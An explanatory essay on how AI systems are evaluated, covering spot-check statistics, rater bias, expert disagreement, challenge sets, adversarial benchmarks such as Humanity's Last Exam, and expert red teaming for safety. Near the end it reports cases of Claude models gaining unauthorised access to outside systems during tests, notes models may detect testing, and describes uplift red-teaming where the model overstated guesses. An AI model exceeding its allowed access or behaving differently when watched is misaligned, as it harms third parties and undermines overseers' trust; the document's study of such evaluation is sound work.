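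This argument is strongest for models that are far apart. The leading models are nearly equal on the general factor, so the remaining 20% can decide which is better for a particular job. Agreement between benchmarks also can't reveal a fault they share, such as not measuring whether code is readable.

Scores have also tracked real progress. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, the best automation rate has risen from 2.5% at the benchmark's launch to 15.8%. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their October study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The rate of progress is harder to establish. METR found that the rate at which maintainers accepted models' work rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference largely disappeared when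 METR included only models that were the best available when released.

Experts also often disagree with each other. When two EuroExec experts ranked the same answers, the correlation between their rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.34, which means they put about two thirds of the pairs of answers in the same order. The experts' judgments gave a stable ranking when averaged over 413 questions, but the work took more than 4,000 hours. Adding a new model to the benchmark would take many of those hours again, ideally from the same people.

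An automatic benchmark can score a new model within days of its release, but it stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all score close to 100%. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two of the group's benchmark developers argue that this is less alarming than it seems and discuss how AI can speed up the making of new benchmarks. Expert reviews go out of date too. The newest model that METR's maintainers judged was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, so their acceptance rates are weak evidence of how much of a current model's code they would merge.

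## How much can a few expert probes prove?

A few probes can prove that a system makes a certain kind of mistake, but they seldom show how often or why. Suppose a patent lawyer pastes three claims into a translation program, and the program leaves out the word "not" in one of them. That example is enough to show that the program sometimes drops negations. The lawyer would need a sample of claims drawn by a known rule to show that it often does, and evidence about the cause of the mistake to show that it is unable to handle them.

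### What one failure proves

The missing "not" proves that the program can make this mistake. A high benchmark score doesn't rule it out, since a program that is right 99% of the time is still wrong 1% of the time. For some decisions, the lawyer only needs to know that the mistake is possible. If a missing "not" could make a client lose the patent, somebody has to check every translation, whether the error rate is 1% or 10%.

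Other people must be able to reproduce the mistake, so the lawyer should keep the source text, the exact prompt, the output, the date and the version of the program. The same prompt can give a different output next time. If the lawyer has the program translate the claim ten times and three of the translations omit the "not", the fault is real but intermittent, and a colleague who tries it once will probably see a correct translation.

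### How often does it fail?

If a program fails on a fraction p of all items, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n random tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a program fails on 2% of items, a tester who tries 50 of them has a 1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64 chance of seeing at least one failure. Out of 100 careful testers who do this, about 64 will find a failure and about 36 will report that the program worked every time.

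A clean record still puts a limit on the failure rate. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which n successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If an AI succeeds in all n tries, and n is more than about 30, its failure rate is probably below about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Fifty successes in a row therefore mean only that the failure rate is probably below 6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this calculation for trials in which no patient had a side effect. It also tells readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. A tester who never compares translations with their sources will find few errors, however many translations they check.

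When there are both successes and failures, p can stand for the success rate, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 18 successes in 30 tries, the observed success rate is 60% and the margin of error is 18 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 78%.

| Random items tried | Chance of seeing a 2% fault at least once | Upper bound on failures after a clean record | Margin around a 60% success rate |
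|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 26% | 30 points |
| 30 | 45% | 10% | 18 points |
| 50 | 64% | 6% | 14 points |
| 150 | 95% | 2% | 8 points |
| 300 | 99.8% | 1% | 6 points |

The margin formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds only for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show that the formula can fail badly on small ones. If a model gets all ten questions right, p(1 − p) is zero, so the margin is also zero, which wrongly implies that ten questions leave no uncertainty. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate. For ten out of ten, it runs from 72% to 100%.

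All these figures assume that the tester drew the items at random. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 avid readers compare published English translations of 15 recent novels with an AI system's versions. After reading about 30 pages of each, the readers preferred the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons. The 95% interval for that share is 44% to 80%, so this part of the study can't show which was better. The readers also compared passages of about 300 words and chose the AI version 32% of the time. For individual novels, that share ranged from 4% to 88%, so a critic who tested only one novel could have confidently favored either the human or the AI version, depending on the novel.

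Thirty passages from one novel are less informative than one passage from each of thirty novels. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to correct the margin of error for related items. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the corrected margin was about three times as wide.

Published scores need margins of error too. *evalci* (2026), which presents a program for comparing models statistically, reports that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often small enough to be due to chance.

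### Publishing only the failures

Suppose a critic tries 40 prompts and publishes only the four that failed. The failures are real, but readers can't estimate a failure rate without the other 36 results. If the critic had published all 40 and the prompts were a random sample, readers could usefully estimate the rate at 10%, with a Wilson interval from 4% to 23%.

The same distortion can arise even when nobody hides anything. If 1,000 people each try five prompts on a system with a 2% failure rate, together they will see about 100 failures, and people are more likely to post a glaring mistake than a correct answer. At that rate, a tester who keeps going until the system fails will need 50 tries on average. Companies create the opposite bias when they fill a demonstration with their best outputs.

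### Does the system lack an ability?

The program may have dropped the "not" because it handles negation badly, or because the claim was very long or contained a misspelling or a rare technical term. The lawyer can find the cause by changing one thing at a time, as Davis did when he replaced "doctor" with "secretary".

For example, the lawyer could take ten long claims that contain a negation and write a second version of each in short sentences. Suppose the program drops the "not" in eight of the long versions and none of the short ones. If length made no difference, the chance of a result this one-sided would be 2 × 0.5^8, or 1 in 128, by the sign test. Twenty translations are enough here because the effect is so large. The lawyer has also learned that the program can translate negation and that splitting long claims helps.

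If the "not" had disappeared from every version, the evidence that the ability was missing would be stronger, though a better prompt might still restore the word. Much broader claims are harder to test. To show that Google Translate understood nothing, Hofstadter would have needed variants that ruled out every other cause of its mistakes.

### Knowing which text is the machine's

Testing more items reduces the margin of error but doesn't remove bias. Most people who do spot checks know they are reading a machine's work, and this knowledge affects their verdict.

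*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) measured the effect with Raymond Queneau's book *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial anecdote in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the anecdote in 30 of those styles, and 556 people then chose whether the book's passage or GPT-4's better matched a given style.

| Labels on the passages | Chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
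| Swapped | 61.5% |

The passages were the same in all three conditions and the researchers assigned people at random, so the labels must have caused the differences. GPT-4 lost 7.5 points when the labels were correct, which turned its small lead into a tie. The gap between correct and swapped labels was 13.7 points for people and 34.3 points for 13 language models that judged the same passages. Using language models as judges therefore doesn't remove the bias if the models are given the labels.

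Other experiments have also found that people tend to rate text lower when they believe AI wrote it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), raters slightly preferred AI-written summaries, paraphrases and persuasive texts when they saw no labels. With labels, they preferred the text labeled "Human Generated", even when the label was wrong. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that people rated essays and stories lower once they knew that ChatGPT had generated some of the content. When they were told that ChatGPT had only edited the text, ratings fell for stories but not significantly for essays. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), readers who believed that AI had written every synopsis gave lower readability scores to the human-written ones too.

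The size of the effect of believing that advice came from an AI depends on what people are judging. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people found the same advice less reliable and less empathetic if they thought it came from an AI, but no harder to understand. The differences were small, less than 0.3 standard deviations. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites nine studies with 6,282 participants, who found identical AI replies more empathetic when they believed a person had written them.

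People still guess who wrote a text when the labels are hidden. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) showed 43 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists answers to readers' letters in a Swedish newspaper, some written by the newspaper's experts and some by GPT-4. The clinicians guessed the source correctly only 45% of the time, but nearly 94% preferred the answer they believed an expert had written. The novel readers guessed correctly in 17 of 30 comparisons, and in 28 they preferred the version they thought a human had written.

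These figures may overstate the bias, because people could have decided which text was better first and then assumed that a human wrote it. Experiments that assign labels at random avoid this problem and show much smaller effects.

A professional stake might add to the bias, since a translator or therapist may not want to find that a machine does their job well. Yet the Swedish clinicians, who didn't know the sources, gave GPT-4's advice significantly higher marks for two of the three kinds of empathy they rated. Hiding the source seems to prevent much of this bias, but it doesn't help when a tester can recognise a colleague's style or when a vendor chooses the items.

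Testers who have already translated a passage may also count every departure from their own version as a mistake. In *Does the perceived source of a translation*, Li and Daems (2025) had 16 translation students revise human and machine translations, and the students changed many segments that contained no errors. Li and Daems cite earlier evidence that translators tend to favour their own version. They also describe an experiment in which professional translators who were misled about the source made the most changes to machine translations they thought were human, so people aren't always more lenient with a text they take for human work.

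Finally, a verdict applies to one version of a system. GPT-4 was among the best models when Haverals and Martin began their project in 2024, but no longer when they ran the experiment in 2025. Their result about labels may well still hold because it concerns readers, but the 55.3% is weak evidence of how well a current model writes.

### When experts disagree

A spot check usually has one judge, and a second expert might reach a different verdict. Translators' low kappa scores show this kind of disagreement, and physicians were split on 22.5% of cases in HealthBench, a large test of language models' medical answers, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely (0.707, where 1 is perfect) than they agreed with each other (0.681). A grader that always gives the most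 typical opinion will agree with many individuals even when that opinion is wrong, so the higher score doesn't make GPT-4.1 the better judge.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 language model answers to messages about mental health. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters agree and near 0 when differences between raters are much larger than differences between answers. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across eight aspects of quality, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most harm.

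Some of the psychiatrists consistently gave higher scores than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews they described different but coherent approaches, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. If one scores an answer 5 and another scores it 1 for these reasons, the average of 3 represents neither opinion. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is, but enough to show that qualified people can differ in this way.

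Experts also disagree with themselves. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who had scored business proposals. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. All three percentages are exact eighths, so there may have been as few as eight scores, and the true rate of change is very uncertain.

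Lin and colleagues also tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict each expert's scores. After training on an expert's own scores, the model matched the expert's score exactly 46% of the time for one expert but only 22% for another. In a second method, the researchers edited the model using a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's stated criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts.

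Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also note that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so the descriptions may be rationalisations. The model may also have been too small to make good use of the descriptions.

Some of this disagreement is noise, and some reflects legitimate differences in standards. Asking experts to score a few items again, without seeing their earlier scores, helps separate the two. If a psychiatrist's scores vary at random, averaging more ratings will help. If one psychiatrist prefers cautious answers both times and another prefers engaging ones both times, they have different standards, and an evaluator should report their scores separately. Consistent strictness is easier to handle, because researchers can standardise each rater's scores, as Microsoft did.

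Experts tend to agree more when the difference is large. Ferstler and colleagues had two readers compare each pair of passages, and the readers preferred the same version 63.7% of the time. When both thought one version was significantly better, they chose the same one 79.5% of the time. A second expert is therefore more likely to agree with a strong preference in a spot check than with a slight one.

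### Finding errors that no score counts

A single example from a spot check can reveal a kind of error that existing scores miss. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether scores based on medical checklists fall when an answer contains a false statement. It measured how often the sound answer in a pair scored higher than the faulty one, counting a tie as half, so chance would give 50%. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the result was 70% when the faulty answer missed a contraindication (a reason not to give a patient a treatment) and only 56% when it gave a wrong dose.

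A model could get many drug doses wrong and lose little of its score if the grading checklist has no item for doses. A pharmacist who reads ten answers might notice one wrong dose and realise that the item is missing. The pharmacist can't tell from ten answers how common the error is, but the people who run the test can add a check for doses and count the errors.

Readers of the translated novels also noticed problems that automatic scores missed. All the automatic measures that Ferstler and colleagues tried favoured the AI translations, but readers complained of choppy sentences and dialogue in which they couldn't tell who was speaking.

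### A protocol for a sound spot check

The patent lawyer can keep this advantage by exploring freely first and then using fresh material to measure whatever turned up:

1. Try anything that seems interesting, and note each kind of mistake.
2. Write down the question, what counts as a failure and how many items to test.
3. Draw new items at random from your own files, with at most one from each document. If you add items because they look hard, report them separately, since they would distort the failure rate.
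4. Get a human translation of each item from someone else, made under normal working conditions.
5. Ask a colleague to shuffle the translations and hide their sources. Guess the sources at the end, to see whether the disguise worked.
6. Run the program several times on each item, and record the version, date and prompt.
7. Ask a second expert to judge the same translations independently.
8. Report every result with its margin of error, and list unexpected kinds of mistake separately.

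Exploration comes before the criteria because people often need to see some output to know what matters. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, spent 12 weeks with a team building a chatbot for university teachers. The developers worked out the criteria together with teaching experts. The experts grew tired of repetitive tasks, which is a good reason to keep the test short.

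Franke Föyen and colleagues removed bullet points from GPT-4's answers to hide their source, and Ferstler and colleagues made the quotation marks uniform for the same reason. Neither group changed the substance of the text.

Three runs on 40 items still count as 40 items, because runs on the same item are related. In Miller's example, running every item a second time reduces the variance of the average score by a third, while doubling the number of items would halve it. A lawyer with limited time should therefore usually read new claims rather than more runs of the same ones. Repeated runs are still useful for checking whether a particular mistake recurs.

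Suppose the lawyer tests 40 claims and, on the first run, finds a serious error in six machine translations and three human ones. Both translations of one claim were wrong, which leaves five claims where only the machine failed and two where only the human did. If they were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would happen 45% of the time, so the lawyer can't say which is better. But the Wilson interval for the machine's failure rate runs from 7% to 29%, and a rate in that range is high enough to justify having someone check every claim.

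## What do tests aimed at weak points add to capability scores?

Once the patent lawyer knows that a translation program sometimes drops the word "not", the lawyer can test for this error by writing twenty claims that each contain a negation and checking whether every translation keeps the negation. Anyone can then run the same claims on the program's next version or on a rival program. Researchers have built larger tests of this kind. These tests show well what a system gets wrong, but a score on deliberately hard items is easy to misread.

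### Challenge sets

*A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (Isabelle, Cherry and Foster, 2017) presents 108 short English sentences written to test translation into French. They cover 26 kinds of difficulty, mostly with three to six sentences each. For example, "John misses Mary" should become "Mary manque à John", with the names swapped, and a program that keeps the English order produces a French sentence that means Mary misses John.

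The test sentences contained almost no words that were rare in the translation systems' training data, so a failure probably came from a sentence's structure rather than its vocabulary. For each translation, three native speakers of French answered one yes-or-no question, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject, and ignored all other mistakes. All three gave the same answer for 89% of the translations, which is far more agreement than is usual when people grade overall quality.

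The table compares an older program that pieces translations together from stored phrases, a neural program trained on the same data, and Google Translate, a much larger neural system.

| Difficulty | Sentences | Phrase-based | Neural | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement with a joint subject ("you and I") | 12 | 17% | 92% | 75% |
| Preposition at the end ("the girl he was dancing with") | 6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
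| Common idioms | 6 | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| Swapped names ("John misses Mary") | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 26 difficulties | 108 | 31% | 53% | 68% |

Google's system was the best overall, but the small neural program beat it on joint subjects and the old phrase-based program beat both on idioms, which a developer could not have learned from any single score.

Giving the phrase-based program extra French text raised its BLEU score by 2.3 points, and replacing it with the neural program raised the score by 2.7. Judged by BLEU, the two changes look about equally useful, but on the challenge set the extra text raised the score by 1 percentage point and the neural program raised it by 22.

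A program that usually succeeds can still fail three examples out of three, so the results for single difficulties only suggest where to look. Isabelle and colleagues also kept random samples of real text for predicting how a system will do on new material, because real documents don't consist entirely of grammatical difficulties like the 108 examples in their set. The method transfers easily. *A Challenge Set for French --> English Machine Translation* (2018) applied it in the other direction and added 199 examples of small grammatical words whose English translation depends on the sentence. WMT's test suites work on the same principle.

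### CheckList

A challenge set depends on its author remembering to include each difficulty. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a more systematic approach from software engineering, where programmers test each function of a program separately. In their method, CheckList, the tester draws up a grid with abilities such as handling negation down the side and three types of test along the top. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes these types, which the lawyer could adapt to translation as follows.

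| Type of test | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple items that need the ability | "The valve is not open" must stay negative |
| Invariance | Changes something that should make no difference | Replacing "doctor" with "secretary" should leave the French pronoun alone |
| Directional expectation | Changes something that should alter the result in a known way | Deleting "not" from a claim should reverse its meaning in the translation |

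Davis was running an invariance test when he swapped the doctor for a secretary.

CheckList includes software that generates many test items quickly. With a template such as "The [part] is not [state]", twenty parts and ten states produce 200 sentences. They all share one pattern, though, so a perfect result would not show that the program can handle a negation in a long patent claim.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList with a team responsible for a commercial program that detects whether a text is positive or negative. The team had already tested the program extensively but still found new bugs it could act on. In another experiment, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who did not, and found almost three times as many bugs. These counts don't measure how much the bugs matter to users, but they suggest that experienced people miss a lot when they test without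 a plan.

### Writing items until the model fails

Experts can only write tests for weaknesses they think of. In adversarial collection, people look for weaknesses by trying items on a working model and keeping those it gets wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) used this method for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. The collection had three rounds:

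1. People wrote items and saw at once whether the current model got them right. They had an incentive to fool it.
2. The researchers set aside some of the new items as a test set and trained a new model with the rest.
3. People then tried to fool the new model, which had learned from the earlier attacks.

The writers also explained their items. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) later labelled three sets of these items by hand, marking the kind of reasoning each one needs, so that researchers could see which kinds are hardest for a model.

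In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into a website for several language tasks. They complained that models quickly reached outstanding scores on benchmarks and then failed on simple examples. Each item should fool the model but not another person, which is meant to keep out trick questions and mistakes.

Writing such items takes skill, and the site hosted a competition in it. According to *longhorns at DADC 2022* (2022), each team submitted 100 questions about short passages, and the team with the highest confirmed rate of model errors won. Such a rate depends on the team as well as the model.

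### Humanity's Last Exam

Organisers can also let experts write whatever they like and use models to throw out the easy questions. The best-known result is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, attracted partly by $500,000 in prizes. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which appeared in Nature, explains how the organisers chose the questions:

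1. A contributor entered a question with a short answer that a program could check, and several leading models tried it.
2. The question went forward only if the models failed. For multiple choice, they had to do worse on average than random guessing.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the contributor to improve it.
4. Organisers and expert reviewers approved the final selection.

More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models, and the public exam includes 2,500 of these. The organisers also keep a private set to check whether models have just memorised the public questions.

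GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 8.0%. According to the Nature paper, such low scores are "partially by design", since the organisers had tried to remove every question that existing models could answer. The models scored above zero partly because their answers vary from one run to the next. However, Claude 4 Sonnet, released after the exam, still scored only 7.8%, so the questions were hard for at least one model that wasn't used to choose them.

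Scores have since risen quickly. GPT-5 reached 25.3%, and in August 2026 Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page with 55.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. That lead is about 15 questions out of 2,500, too few to show which model is better.

### Wrong answer keys

Filtering by model failure can raise the share of questions whose official answers are wrong. A model that answers such a question correctly counts as having failed, so the question passes the filter. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and the models "failed" on all of them, those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that went forward.

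The reviewers then had to catch errors in the answers, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check it fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation, audited the chemistry and biology answers and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading in light of published research. The organisers' own preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), gives lower rates of expert disagreement with the answers, at 15.4% for the public exam and about 18% for a sample from biology, chemistry and health. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or physically impossible answers to 16 of the 99 questions its researchers examined closely.

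Even the lowest of these rates would limit how high a model could score by answering correctly. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that got everything right would score about 85%. A model that scored 95% would have to be reproducing some of the wrong answers, most likely because it had seen the published ones.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tried to repair the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some of the revised questions had a mistake only in the worked explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and many of the unsettled ones needed specialists the team did not have. The counts therefore don't show that three quarters of the answers were wrong.

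One of the corrections shows how hard it can be to say what counts as an error. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a second, usually smaller model propose words, which the main model accepts or rejects. The question was what share of proposals the main model should accept if the same model is used for both roles. The official answer was slightly less than all of them, because proposing and checking words involve different calculations on the chip, which round differently. The auditors changed the answer to all of them, which is right in theory, but an engineer who had run the check on real hardware might still prefer the original.

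The seven models in Zhai and colleagues' results table gained between 7.8 and 11.5 percentage points on the corrected exam. On questions where the auditors changed the problem or the answer, scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. These gains may be somewhat inflated. The auditors used models' answers to help find suspicious questions, so they were more likely to notice a wrong answer key when the models' answers differed from it than when they happened to match it. Experts made the final decisions, but models also suggested some of the corrections.

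The only change in the models' order on the full exam was that two models that had tied for fourth place moved slightly apart. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first and GPT-5.2 third, although the gap between them shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. Wrong answer keys therefore distorted the exam's measure of how much models know much more than its ranking of them.

### Is it fair to the model that failed?

The main objection to adversarial tests is that they are biased against the model used to select the items. Suppose models A and B each answer 70% of a large pool of questions correctly, and their errors are independent. If a tester builds a test from 100 questions that A got wrong, A will score 0 and B about 70, although the two are equally good. Real models tend to fail on many of the same questions, which reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it.

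In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues measured the effect with 18 language models. They filtered four existing test sets, two on inference and two on common sense, with each model in turn. The filter trains many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the items, removes the items that most classifiers get right, and repeats until few easy items remain. The researchers then tested all 18 models on every filtered version.

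Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one of the inference sets, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, when guessing would give about 33%.

The ranking also depended on which model filtered the set. A model usually fell several places when the researchers tested it on the set it had filtered, and none rose. A company whose model served as the filter could fairly complain about the model's rank.

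Some of the reshuffling may be noise. When 18 models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move one of them several places. On the two common-sense sets, where scores stayed well above chance, the stronger models still tended to score higher, though their order varied. An exam on which every model scores below 10% has the same problem, and Humanity's Last Exam warns against treating small changes near zero as progress.

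Five people had labelled each inference item, and Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the filtering model, the less these people had agreed about the items that remained. Some of these items may be truly difficult, while others are ambiguous or mislabelled. The wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam are consistent with the same process.

The evidence is thinner for items that people write to fool a model. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, people wrote items to fool a model called RoBERTa-Large. Most of the models that Phang and colleagues tested on these items did no better than guessing, but RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse than guessing. Only the largest models of a newer family, DeBERTa, clearly beat chance. This fits the objection, but the study included only two targeted models, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion. All of the models tested are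 at least five years old, so these scores don't show how current models would do.

The challenge set for French may be slightly unfair for a similar reason. Isabelle and colleagues chose their sentences based partly on the known weaknesses of phrase-based programs, which probably widened the neural program's lead. A set based on the weaknesses of neural programs would have included more idioms.

Filtering items with several different models, as Humanity's Last Exam did, spreads the penalty among them but doesn't remove ambiguous items, which all the models tend to get wrong. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and never judging a set's difficulty by the score of the model that helped make it.

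### Recovering an average from a hard sample

A tester who controls which items are selected can test hard ones and still estimate the average accurately. Suppose a company has 1,000 documents to translate and knows that 100 are hard, perhaps because they are long contracts. It tests 50 hard documents and finds 20 bad translations, then tests 50 easy ones and finds 1. The sample's overall error rate of 21% is far too high an estimate for the whole collection, because half of the sample was hard but only a tenth of the collection is.

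The remedy is to weight each group by its true share:

0.10 × 20/50 + 0.90 × 1/50 = 0.04 + 0.018 = 0.058

The estimated failure rate is 5.8%. The same idea works when every document has its own chance of selection:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

N is the number of documents in the collection, and the sum runs over the ones tested. yᵢ is 1 if the translation of document i was bad and 0 if it was good, and πᵢ is the chance that document i was chosen for the test. Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting. Each hard document had a 50/100 chance of being chosen, so each of the 20 failures among them counts as 2. Each easy document had a 50/900 chance, so the single failure there counts as 18. The total is 20 × 2 + 18 = 58 failures out of 1,000 documents, or 5.8% again.

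The estimate depends heavily on that one easy document. It would be 4.0% if the document had been translated well, and 7.6% if one more easy document had failed. If the average matters most, the company should test more easy documents next.

The formula requires that each item's chance of selection be known and greater than zero, and adversarial tests usually meet neither condition. Humanity's Last Exam meets neither, because its organisers discarded the questions that the models could answer, which left those questions with no chance of selection, and its contributors didn't draw from a list of all expert questions, so the chances for the rest are unknown. Weighting can't correct for the discarded questions. The 70,000 attempts suggest that the models could answer most of what people tried, but those people were trying to defeat the models, so even that result isn't an average over ordinary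 questions. The sentences in a challenge set have no selection probability, because people made them up instead of drawing them from a collection.

### What the hard items are good for

A random sample of 100 of the company's documents would contain about 10 hard ones and about 6 bad translations, which is not many to learn from. The sample with 50 hard documents produced 21 bad translations. That is enough to sort by type and find, for instance, that most involve nested clauses. The company can then send contracts to a human translator and leave the rest to the machine, a division it could not have worked out from the 5.8% average alone.

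Hard questions also help distinguish strong systems that score close together at the top of an ordinary test. Leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions, when Humanity's Last Exam came out. On that exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored over 20%, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 8%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and the exam's makers could not have chosen questions to disadvantage any of these models, because all three came out later.

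Finally, a targeted test can catch a fault that is too rare to move an average. French speakers say that they brush "the teeth" to themselves, and Google's 2016 system translated such sentences correctly when the subject was "I" or a third person but not when it was "you". News reports rarely tell readers to brush their teeth, so the mistake would barely have changed the system's score on WMT's news articles. It would have mattered a lot to a dentist translating instructions for patients.

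## What does expert red teaming add to safety evaluation?

Expert red teaming can find serious failures that are too rare to affect an average score. Testers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully so that its developers can fix the faults. Virologists, chemists and security specialists now do this for AI companies and governments, often before a model's release. A dangerous result is strong evidence of a problem, but a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence of safety, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested.

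### Why averages suit safety badly

In a capability test, a right answer to one question makes up for a wrong answer to another. Safe answers don't offset dangerous ones in the same way. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone who is suicidal, a thousand harmless conversations about recipes don't make up for it.

Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, which is a safety score of 99.999%. If people hold ten million conversations with it every day, it gives dangerous advice 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. An evaluator who reads 10,000 random conversations has a

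1 − 0.99999^10,000 = 0.095

or 9.5% chance of seeing even one case. A rival that is slightly rude in 1% of conversations would have a lower score and do far less harm.

Like expert red teamers, people who want to misuse a system choose their requests deliberately. If its safeguards stop 99.9% of harmful requests, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000). If the successful attempt keeps working, that person can reuse it and share it with others, and the 99.9% figure no longer describes the protection against them.

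Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four real failures of a rare kind. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

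That is one incident per 120 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to do this. The first three incidents came from a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, or one per 47,000. Either rate would be too low to show up in an average. The first scan also missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth incident.

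### How developers and institutes use specialists

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two forms of Anthropic's strongest model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The system card for an earlier version, Mythos 5.1, explains how Anthropic tested it with specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence.

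Most of the specialists used a near-final version of the model without the usual safety training, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. They developed catastrophic scenarios with its help, then rated its contribution, or "uplift", from 0 to 4. A 0 meant it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 meant it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it was like consulting a world leader in the field. A second scale, from 0 to 3, measured how feasible the resulting plan was.

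The biologists' median uplift rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet rated an Anthropic model as comparable to a world leader.

The written comments were at least as informative as the ratings. The model presented guesses as figures and reassured users that practical obstacles didn't matter, then backed down when someone objected. Users who knew how to challenge it caught these errors, while others carried them forward. A benchmark can't measure this difference because it doesn't involve users.

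Anthropic also ran a 16-hour exercise on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in language models. Two of the biologists specialized in plant diseases, and their teams scored slightly higher on average. But the graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This suggests the model made up for much of the generalists' missing expertise, though five teams are too few to say how much.

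Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a later exercise with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model evidently saved the teams a lot of work but did not make their plans practical.

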